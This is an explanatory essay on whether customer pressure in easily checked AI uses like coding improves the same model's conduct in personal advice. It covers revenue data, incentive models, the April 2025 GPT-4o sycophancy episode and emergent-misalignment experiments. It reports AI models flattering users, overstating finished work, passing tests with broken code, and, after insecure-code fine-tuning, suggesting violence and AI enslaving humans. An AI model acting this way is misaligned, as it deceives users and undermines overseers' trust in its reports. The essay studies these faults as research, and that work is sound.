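# Whether market discipline in one domain shapes a general-purpose AI model's conduct everywhere

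## What is being asked, and why one model serves many markets

A general-purpose AI model is a single trained system that a developer sells for many kinds of work. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini write software, answer personal questions and, when people run them as agents, carry out errands by operating other programs. Customers differ greatly in how well they can judge what they get. A programmer often notices a bad answer within minutes, but someone who asks for comfort after a quarrel may enjoy a bad answer and may never learn that it was bad.

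Market discipline is the pressure on a developer to fix a model's faults because customers who notice them complain, leave or pay less. This pressure is strongest in uses where customers check the work. How it affects the same model's conduct in other uses is an open question. That conduct might also improve, stay the same, or get worse.

The term was used in finance before it was applied to AI. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2000), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, divides market discipline into monitoring, investors' ability to assess a firm accurately, and influence, their ability to make managers act on that assessment. At the time, economists had substantial evidence of monitoring but little evidence of influence. The distinction also applies to AI, since a customer who notices a fault in a model has not yet caused the developer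 to change it.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses "market discipline" in a different sense. In its model of an economy, AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work to chasing a test score. This reduces demand for labor, which lowers wages and makes the remaining useful work more profitable at the margin. An agent that puts some weight on profit then diverts less. Discipline by customers works by getting the developer to change the model, whereas in Pinter's economy no customer complains and the agent's objective stays fixed.

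### Three uses of one model

Take a programmer who asks a model for a function and runs the project's tests. The test software reports a failure in seconds, and the programmer knows which lines the model has just written. If this happens often, the developer hears about it or loses the account. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, could judge success in a study of coding sessions by verifiable evidence such as passing tests or committed work, meaning code that has gone into the project's record. Few other kinds of work leave anything so easy to count. Coding also makes up a large share of what agents do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of all agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface for programmers. (A tool call is a model's instruction to outside software,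 by which it acts instead of only writing text.)

That evening another user describes an argument at home and asks the same model whether the partner is to blame. The model has only one side of the story, but it agrees. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts warrant. Nobody is well placed to object, because the user is pleased and the partner never sees the exchange. If the relationship fails a year later, no one can tell how much the advice contributed. The developer probably faces no penalty for the fault, and a pleased user may come back more often.

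The third customer leaves an agent to clean up a set of business records overnight and reads its summary in the morning. If the agent deleted the wrong folder, the customer finds out by lunchtime and complains angrily to the developer. If it skipped the most awkward tenth of the records and reported the job as complete, the customer may find out next month, or not at all. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes much the same fault in real use, with models that stop early on large tasks, claim to have finished, and leave out or play down what they skipped.

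People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent use full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission at each step, in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they still watch it, but they no longer review every action.

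### Strong and weak feedback

In a strong-feedback domain, customers notice faults soon, trace them to the model and cost the developer revenue by switching. In a weak-feedback domain, they notice faults late, rarely or never, or they like the faults. The strength of feedback on a use depends on how visible faults are, how soon they appear, how easily customers can trace them to the model and how ready customers are to switch. All four are matters of degree, and a single use can have strong feedback on one fault and weak feedback on another, as the overnight errand does.

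Visibility is whether the customer can recognize a fault. Economists call a service a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it; *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) gives financial, medical and legal services as examples. Competition does not automatically fix this problem. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both the expert sellers and the buyers in a simulated credence market. The sellers mostly set prices that gave them an obvious incentive to always supply the cheap treatment. The buyers expected to be cheated and stayed away, and competition did not appear to discipline the sellers. Chatbots do not set their own prices, so the result is better evidence about this kind of market than about AI developers. Flattering advice may be an even harder case, because a cheated patient would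 object on learning the truth, while a flattered user might not.

Feedback needs to be fast because developers replace their models often. A complaint that arrives after a year may concern a model the developer no longer sells, and by then engineers can hardly reconstruct what went wrong. A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but people may never find out whether advice about leaving a job was good.

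Attribution is whether the customer or anyone else can trace the harm to the product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts transport with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, the harm is fairly easy to trace and the company's reputation suffers at once. When people blame a recommendation feed for a social ill, researchers still dispute the cause years later, and market forces have arguably done little to make the feeds safer. The essay observes that Waymo, which had the most careful safety culture of four self-driving companies, also did best commercially, while Cruise fell behind and Uber sold its unit. It treats this correlation as causal, but part of the cause was regulatory action rather than customer choice, because regulators revoked Cruise's license.

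A fault that customers have seen and traced hurts the developer only if those customers are ready to switch. A firm that has built its workflows and prompt libraries around one model cannot easily leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) works out the consequences for a vendor, a business customer and a regulator. The customer can recover some fraction δ of its losses when it has evidence of harm, and a switching cost s shrinks that fraction to δ/(1 + s). Customers who cannot act on evidence have less reason to gather it. With less evidence, the vendor faces a smaller risk of penalties and spends less on preventing harm. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces it to 0.37 when s is 9 and to 0.27 when s is 1. Adding an independent audit when s is 1 reduces it to zero. The inputs are illustrative,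 so the results indicate only the direction of these effects, not their size.

### Why all the uses share one set of weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, software runs the model on a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's prediction of each next word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding to users.

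Fine-tuning trains this model further on selected examples or rewards. With examples, the developer collects prompts and the answers it wants, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so the developer doesn't need to supply an answer to copy. The score, called the reward, can come from software tests, from people who compare two answers, or from another model acting as judge.

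Frontier training is so expensive that a developer usually builds a few main models and sells them to everyone. The coding product and the chat product may therefore run on the same weights and differ only in their system prompts and available tools. Ordinary training does not restrict an adjustment made for coding to coding tasks.

A little calculus shows how much follows from that. Write w for the weights, R(w) for the average reward on coding tasks and C(w) for some measure of good conduct in personal advice. A small RL step moves the weights by η∇R, where η is the step size and ∇R is the direction in which the coding reward rises fastest. Conduct in personal advice then changes by approximately

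ΔC ≈ η ∇C · ∇R

The product is positive when the adjustments that raise the coding reward also improve advice, near zero when the two are largely unrelated, and negative when they conflict. Transfer is a change in conduct in one domain caused by training in another. Shared weights make transfer possible, but they don't determine whether the change is for better or worse.

Suppose that programmers' complaints lead a developer to train its model to admit when code does not work. The good conduct has transferred if the model also starts telling users who complain about their partners that it has heard only one side, and has stayed within programming if the model still blames the absent partner. Redwood Research describes a possible commercial version of the second outcome, in which companies gather good enough training data for the easily verified tasks that matter to their own research, but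 performance on hard-to-check safety research barely changes.

Bad conduct can transfer from one domain to another. For example, if coding tests are easy to cheat, training can reward code that passes without working, and the model may then learn to make work look finished in its errands and reports too. Redwood Research suspects that something like this causes the overselling it describes. Experimenters have produced a more extreme form, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to bad conduct of many kinds.

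### Does commerce pay for alignment?

People who expect the market to make AI trustworthy start from what a product must do to sell. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner (2023) addressed companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He argued that the obstacle to deployment could well be alignment, the problem of getting a system to reliably do what people intend. A company could hardly deploy a model throughout the economy if it could not ensure that the model would obey the law. In his view, even if alignment proved to be the obstacle in only half of the plausible futures, solving it would be enormously valuable.

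*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on a race. It argues that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." A robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately, and organizations give a system consequential work only after it has performed well on less consequential work. The essay still calls for regulation to fill the gaps that the market leaves.

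Sellers report the same pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability." He has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a firm that buys an agent to automate office work has no use for flattery and can be seriously harmed by faked results.

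*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues formally that a user who consults several differently misaligned models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. The result assumes approximate market alignment, which means roughly that some weighted mix of the providers' aims is close to the user's own. It also requires the user to consult more than one model, which the person asking about a partner may not want to do.

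The opposing view is that customers pay only for fixes to faults they can see. One commenter on Aschenbrenner's essay agreed that companies would fix whatever stopped them from selling, but warned that developers who solved only those problems would probably fool themselves into thinking their systems were safe when they only appeared to be. Another commenter defended the essay by pointing out that it relied on governments, the media and public advocacy as well as consumers. That is a fair reading, and it means that much of the essay's case does not rest on market discipline from customers.

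The most developed recent statement of this view is a Redwood Research post based mainly on one researcher's heavy use of two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The post gives about a 70% chance that the faults it describes will be greatly reduced within a year on the kind of tasks the researcher was running, but considers it very likely that similar faults will persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. It says commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch."

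*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) goes further and reports experiments in which optimizing language models for market success produced misalignment. Its examples are sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, where the audience rewards persuasion and much of the harm from deception falls on the public. If the result holds outside the laboratory, the market sometimes rewards faults as well as overlooking them.

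Both camps expect visible faults to shrink, but they disagree about what happens to the rest. The argument that a system must first prove itself on lesser work assumes that good conduct where people can check predicts good conduct where they cannot. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* identifies this as a central difficulty, because people can be confident about a model's conduct in situations they cannot check only if it behaves well for the right reasons. Optimism about the market is therefore justified only if faults come to light in every domain in time, or if repairs spread from the domains where they do. Neither the Knight essay nor the Redwood post measures whether repairs spread.

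### The chain from complaint to conduct

Pressure from programmers can improve the advice about the partner only if four things happen in turn: customers notice a fault, the developer responds, training changes, and the change transfers to that advice.

Customers may not notice, or may notice and stay because leaving is too expensive. The developer may see the complaints and judge that some other improvement will earn more. It may also respond without any training, by adding a line to the coding product's standing instructions or a second program that reviews the output. This leaves the weights unchanged, so there is nothing to transfer. If the developer does change the training, the model moves toward whatever the grader scores, which can differ from what customers complained about.

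The last link depends on whether the correction gave the model a broad disposition to report its own failures or a narrow rule about failing tests. The chain can also start in a domain with weak feedback. If users reward flattery and a developer trains on that feedback, the model may end up praising bad code.

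## How customers' reactions reach a model, and when they do not

Customers who notice a fault put pressure on the developer mainly by spending less, so their influence depends on how much they were already spending. At Anthropic, whose accounts are now public, businesses and programmers provide most of the revenue, while a large share of conversations are personal.

### Where the money and the traffic come from

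Anthropic applied for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its registration statement (S-1) shows in detail who pays for a frontier model. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 80% of it from usage-based sales, in which customers pay for what they use instead of a fixed fee. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

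Such customers can act on a grievance quickly. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that many large ones can cut their spending before their contracts end. He also reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Most customers who switched presumably moved from one Claude model to the next, so this doesn't prove that they would leave Anthropic as readily. It does mean that the company replaces the weights its customers rely on about twice a year, and each replacement is a chance to fix a problem.

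There is some sign that customers use this freedom. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a rough patch in practical quality, when people disliked three successive Opus models and a rival model from OpenAI impressed them. He also mentions a data retention problem and a possible summer lull, so quality is only one possible cause. Quality here covers ability as well as conduct, so customers who left may have wanted a more capable model rather than objected to dishonesty.

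The share of revenue that comes from code is harder to determine, because the reported figures group revenue by how customers pay rather than by what they do. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest driver of growth. He said that it passed an annual revenue rate of $2.5 billion in February, and that Claude Code and enterprise customers together generated more than half of revenue. First-quarter revenue was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code alone would have accounted for roughly an eighth. This estimate leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that firms on Anthropic's enterprise plan spend less than $75 a month on average for each employee who doesn't write code.

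For its June Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. About 35% were personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends, when people turned from slide decks to emotional support and medical questions. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of what these conversations produced. Guidance made up 11%, and more than 80% of the conversations that produced it were personal. These are shares of conversations, not of money, so a request for a recipe counts as much as a request for an app.

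OpenAI's usage is better documented than its revenue. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and that people with individual accounts mostly want practical guidance, help with writing, and information. The sample excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents technical work. Within consumer accounts, the share of messages about work fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* gives an outside estimate of Codex's revenue, about $1 billion a year in January 2026. That estimate is not enough to work out how much of OpenAI's income depends on people who check their results.

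Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that Axios linked the shift towards personal use to OpenAI's new advertising business, whereas Anthropic sells no advertisements and earns its revenue from metered usage and subscriptions. Advertising can make personal conversation profitable without bringing it any more scrutiny. An advertiser wants people to keep using the product, so if flattery brings them back, the advertiser has no reason to complain about it.

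People who give strong feedback and people who give weak feedback are also drifting into separate products. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found coding tasks moving out of the chat product and into automated workflows that call the model directly. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in that direct traffic and fell by 18% in chat, as PPC Land reported. Personal use of chat rose from 35% to 42%, partly because a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in casual users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex is similarly drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. As the two groups separate, it becomes easier to fix the programmers' product without fixing the other one. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in September 2026, when it began merging Cowork with its chat product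 so that a user can go from a simple question to a long task in one conversation.

Claude Code users also step in less often than chat users do, so they have fewer good chances to notice that something is wrong. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

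### How a developer divides its effort

A developer that hears mostly from programmers must decide how much to spend on everyone else. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of decision in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about employers and workers. In their model, a worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some. A bonus for a measured task gets more of it done. But if effort on one task makes effort on another harder, the bonus also draws the worker away from the unmeasured tasks. Their best-known example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill for the test and neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and ability to speak and write well.

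When the employer can measure task 1 and cannot measure task 2 at all, the best bonus rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task grows more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much work on one adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. Because of the term B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, the bonus should be lower when the unmeasured task is more valuable or the two tasks compete more. In some cases the employer does best to pay a flat wage, even with a good measure of task 1.

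In Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, an employer can deliberately choose a weak bonus, but a market can't. Firms that want working code will pay for it, and they have no way to agree to pay a little less so that the developer still gives some attention to lonely users.

Their analysis also leaves out transfer between the worker's tasks, which can occur in an AI model because its tasks share weights. The following extension adds transfer, using invented numbers as an illustration, and is not a result from their paper.

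Suppose a developer puts effort a into domain A, where feedback is strong, and effort b into domain B, where it is weak. Conduct in A equals a. Conduct in B equals b + s·a, where s is the amount of transfer. The market pays m_A for each unit of good conduct in A and m_B for each unit in B. The two efforts cost ½(a² + b² + 2k·a·b), where k measures crowding-out, meaning how much harder work on one domain makes work on the other. The developer maximizes

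m_A·a + m_B·(b + s·a) − ½(a² + b² + 2k·a·b)

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two conditions, a + k·b = m_A + s·m_B and b + k·a = m_B. Their solution is

a = (m_A + (s − k)·m_B) / (1 − k²) and b = m_B − k·a

so that conduct in B is m_B + (s − k)·a. One more unit of pressure in A therefore changes conduct in B by (s − k)/(1 − k²). As long as k lies between 0 and 1 the denominator is positive, and the sign depends only on whether transfer exceeds crowding-out.

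With k = 0.3 and m_B = 0.4, doubling the reward in A has these effects:

| Transfer s | Reward m_A | Effort on A | Effort on B | Conduct in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

When the reward in A doubles, the developer cuts its direct effort on B by well over half, whether transfer is large (s = 0.5) or small (s = 0.1). Someone who examined only its budgets and staffing would be equally worried in both cases. But when s is 0.5, the users in B end up better off, because enough of the work done for programmers reaches them. When s is 0.1, they lose about a third of the good conduct they had.

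The formula holds only while the developer still does some work on B. With s at 0.1, that work stops when m_A reaches about 1.3, by which point conduct in B has fallen to 0.13. Beyond this point, more pressure in A improves conduct in B slightly, because there is no work on B left to crowd out. Transfer can also be negative, in which case pressure in A worsens conduct in B through both transfer and crowding-out. Crowding-out can be negative too, meaning that work on A makes work on B easier. For example, a good test for false claims about code may need only small changes to catch false claims about paperwork.

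Experiments can estimate s if they include a control trained on generic helpfulness, since any extra training may shift conduct a little. There is much less evidence about k. Computing capacity may well be the main constraint, because Anthropic told investors that it had sought more than cloud providers were willing to supply. Money probably is not, as the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and could hire another team. The attention of senior staff is scarce in any firm. Within a single training run, giving more weight to the reward for one quality gives less to the others.

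The illustration also assumes that effort on A produces good conduct in A, when it may instead produce higher test scores. It leaves out how the developer makes a repair, which can determine s before training begins.

### From complaint to repair

An engineer who decides to act on a complaint can do it in several ways, and most of them leave the shared weights alone.

Customers' reactions can change the model itself through training, when the developer adds cases of the fault to the next round of fine-tuning. Anthropic did this when it chose to repair Claude's relationship advice first. Training is slow and somewhat risky, because a change meant for one kind of conversation may disrupt others, and someone then has to test all of them. Because its effects can spread in this way, training is also the main way a repair can reach uses that nobody complained about.

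Changing a system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation in a product, is much quicker. An engineer can do it in an afternoon. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps, but they do not apply to companies that call the model directly. Adding a line against flattery to those prompts would therefore affect people who use the apps, but not the customers of a start-up that sells a companionship service built on the same model.

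Filters act on a model's output. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, can compare its suggestions with public code and block those that match. This deals with programmers' loud complaints that the assistant copied other people's work. But the underlying model is as likely to copy as before, and could still do so in a product without the filter.

A developer may also train a separate model for one use. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for coding agents. ChatGPT also ran its own version of GPT-4o at one time, which had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). After two versions split, a change to one doesn't reach the other unless the developer repeats it. The separation is seldom complete, though, because both versions keep what they learned before the split and a developer can use the same training examples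 for both.

Customers can bring about much the same separation by choosing different models for different work. In Anthropic's June data, Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Opus is the expensive line, and the cheaper ones, such as Sonnet, have separate weights. If programmers complained about Opus and Anthropic retrained it, the other 90% of chat and Cowork conversations would benefit only if Anthropic also chose to retrain the other models in the same way, which it may well do. The premise that one model serves every market therefore holds only for some pairs of uses.

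Routing sends a conversation to whichever existing model suits it best. In September 2025, OpenAI began routing ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a slower model that reasons before it answers. This can improve conduct in a use where customer feedback is very weak, without new training. The model that would otherwise have replied is unchanged, so it still replies as before when the router fails to recognize the distress.

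In the illustration, a repair by prompt, filter or router has an s of zero. Only the crowding-out then affects B, and with k at 0.3, each unit of pressure in A leaves B worse off by about 0.33. Quick repairs also delay the slower repair to the weights. Once the patched product stops offending people, they stop complaining, and more urgent work takes priority.

Complaints about code may be more likely than others to take the slow route, through training. A programmer's complaint usually comes with a failing case, which is nearly a training task already because software can score the next attempt. Sacra describes Claude Code's users as developers who generate constant feedback. A complaint about bad advice after a quarrel comes with no such test. The model's developer has to decide what a good answer would have been and then find a grader able to recognize one, so adding a sentence to the system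 prompt probably looks more attractive. If this is right, the shared weights mostly reflect what programmers wanted, and users in domains with weak feedback depend more on patches. This remains an inference, since no developer publishes a count of complaints by route.

### When a scandal in one use threatens sales in another

Pressure can also pass between uses independently of the model's weights, because the products share a company name. Birger Wernerfelt's *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988) models the commercial side of this. A firm with an established product must decide whether to launch a new one under the same name. If it does, buyers who find the new product bad think less of both, so the firm has in effect posted the old product's reputation as a bond. A firm that knows its new product is poor would rather not risk that reputation, so buyers can reasonably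 take the shared name as a sign of quality.

A model developer's sales to programmers and businesses act as a bond, because the developer would lose a share of them in a public scandal. Better conduct in companionship or advice (B) makes a scandal less likely. This raises the value of that conduct by the fall in the chance of a scandal, times the share of sales that would be lost, times the value of the sales. In the illustration, this adds to m_B, and it works even when transfer is poor. With s at 0.1 and m_A at 1, raising m_B from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts conduct in B from 0.20 to 0.30, which undoes nearly all the damage from the doubled pressure in A.

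Wernerfelt's buyers, however, discover that a product is bad by using it. People who receive flattering advice often don't notice that it is bad, and an undiscovered fault puts no bond at risk. The argument therefore applies to domains where feedback is weak only when someone else exposes the fault. That could be a journalist, a researcher, a court, or a user who notices the fault and posts the exchange.

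Business customers who hear the news must then believe that the product they buy has the same fault. A firm that uses a model to review code has good reason to worry if it learns that the model flatters people, because the model may also be praising bad code. The same firm might not care about reports that the model writes clumsy bedtime stories. Product names probably matter a little. Anthropic sells nearly everything as Claude, while OpenAI sells its coding agent as Codex, though few Codex buyers can be unaware that the same company makes ChatGPT. Customers must also be able to leave, and those who pay by usage can.

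A developer that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to avoid scandals, but it can do that without fixing its model's faults. It can launch the riskier product under another name or settle complaints quietly. Regulators may also step in. In October 2026, for instance, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection and product safety. But that pressure comes from the state and would exist even if every customer were content.

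### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case in which users' reactions affected a model's weights and made the model worse. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

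The company says it trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules of conduct, and user approval. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users can press under an answer. This was sensible, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when an answer agrees with them. The update included other changes meant to make better use of the model's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

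An example with invented numbers shows how such a shift can change a model's behavior. Suppose a user announces a foolish plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings carry 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.69. At 40% the two answers tie, and at 50% the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. RL repeatedly favors the winning answer, so a modest change in the weights can produce a large change in conduct without anyone deciding that flattery is good.

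Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which cover such things as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its required pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Management released the update because of the good results, despite a few testers' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call."

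The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The new reward also came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training had already pushed the model towards what users rate highly. Such a trial can reveal an update that users dislike, but an update that users like too much will appear to succeed.

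For two days after the launch, OpenAI's staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they intended. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users were complaining that the model had become obsequious. Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about what he called a big story. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

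The quick repair and the thorough one came within a day of each other. The rollback replaced the weights, which also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI could do this because it still had the old version and only four days had passed.

The episode is good evidence that user feedback can degrade a model, because OpenAI blamed its own reward signal when it had reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, since the company calls its findings an early assessment and blames a combination of changes. In explaining the correction, OpenAI's two accounts mention feedback but not canceled subscriptions or lost business customers, and *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks everyone who had spoken up. The thumbs ratings and the public criticism both came from users, but they pushed the model in opposite directions. A user rates a pleasing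 answer right after receiving it, while someone who reads a screenshot of another person's conversation has no stake in the compliment and can see that it is absurd.

The criticism was effective because some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the change reached them all at once, and it was crude enough to be funny. People could also compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. A slower drift, or flattery confined to one kind of conversation, would have given critics none of these advantages. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April. Those discussions were about the version it later restored, which was more balanced than the April one. Public criticism had removed the excess, but it was left to the company's own tests to detect any milder flattery that remained.

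OpenAI said it would build those tests. It added sycophancy to the checks a model must pass before launch, promised to let behavior problems block a release even when user trials looked good, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

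In its first account, the company also promised users more control, including a choice among several default personalities. This may suit people who found the April version cloying, but it is less clearly a remedy for those who enjoyed it, because they can choose the most agreeable personality and rate it highly.

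## Why training in one domain changes behavior in others

How much a change made for programmers affects other users depends on what the model learns from the training examples, which can be much more than the people who chose them intended. Most experiments on this have studied bad conduct, and the best-known case began with computer code.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security hole and no warning or comment. The code in one answer copied a file as requested, then gave everyone on the computer permission to alter it. The original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time on new coding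 tasks.

The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a user who has had enough of her husband should do. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and, separately, for coherence, so the researchers could discard gibberish. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The fine-tuned model suggested that the wife hire a hitman, advised a bored user to search the medicine cabinet for something to make them woozy, and said that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

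This was emergent misalignment, and it differed from a simple loss of safety training. The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained instead to comply with such requests did so, but didn't give malicious answers to ordinary questions.

The figures of 20% and 50% come from the top of a wide range. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original team picked the eight questions because they brought out interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve models with downloadable weights showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In the runs where misconduct appeared, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average, so a developer who stopped training earlier could often have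 had the skill without the misconduct.

A broader test gives a similar impression. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen bad datasets and measured eight faults separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. After training on insecure code, the models averaged 0.00 on the original eight questions, but their discrimination score worsened. The two newest models changed least, though for one of them this may be because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between size and susceptibility, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

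### Why the apparent motive seems to matter

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the user had asked for code with security holes, for instance to use in teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code.

Both versions contained vulnerable code, so the vulnerabilities can't be the whole explanation. The versions differed in the kind of assistant their answers implied. A helpful teacher writes vulnerable code for a class that needs to study it, while someone who gives the same code to an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious. The researchers hypothesize that fine-tuning picks up the assistant's apparent intent as well as the content of its answers. This is plausible for a system that was first trained to predict text, because a good guess about who is writing helps predict what comes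 next. However, the result rests on how the models answered ordinary questions, and Domingues and colleagues note that some treatments for emergent misalignment only hide it behind contextual triggers.

Even fine-tuning on number sequences can make a model give misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Many of the numbers it produced had ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the lists alone. It gave misaligned answers too, most often when questions were in the same format as the number task.

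If intent is what matters, two faults that harm a customer equally may have very different effects on the model's behavior in other domains. A program that fails because the problem was hard gives the model little evidence about its own character, while one that looks finished but conceals a defect suggests an assistant that deceives people.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment beyond code. They generated obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers in each of health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, and trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set. Every set produced broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong sets produced slightly more. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted absurd answers as incoherent, since the obviously wrong sets led to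 more of those. Still, errors that customers would have trouble spotting harmed the model's general conduct at least as much as obvious ones.

### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. The team used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these activations down into 2.1 million simpler components, or features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and responds to only some kinds of text.

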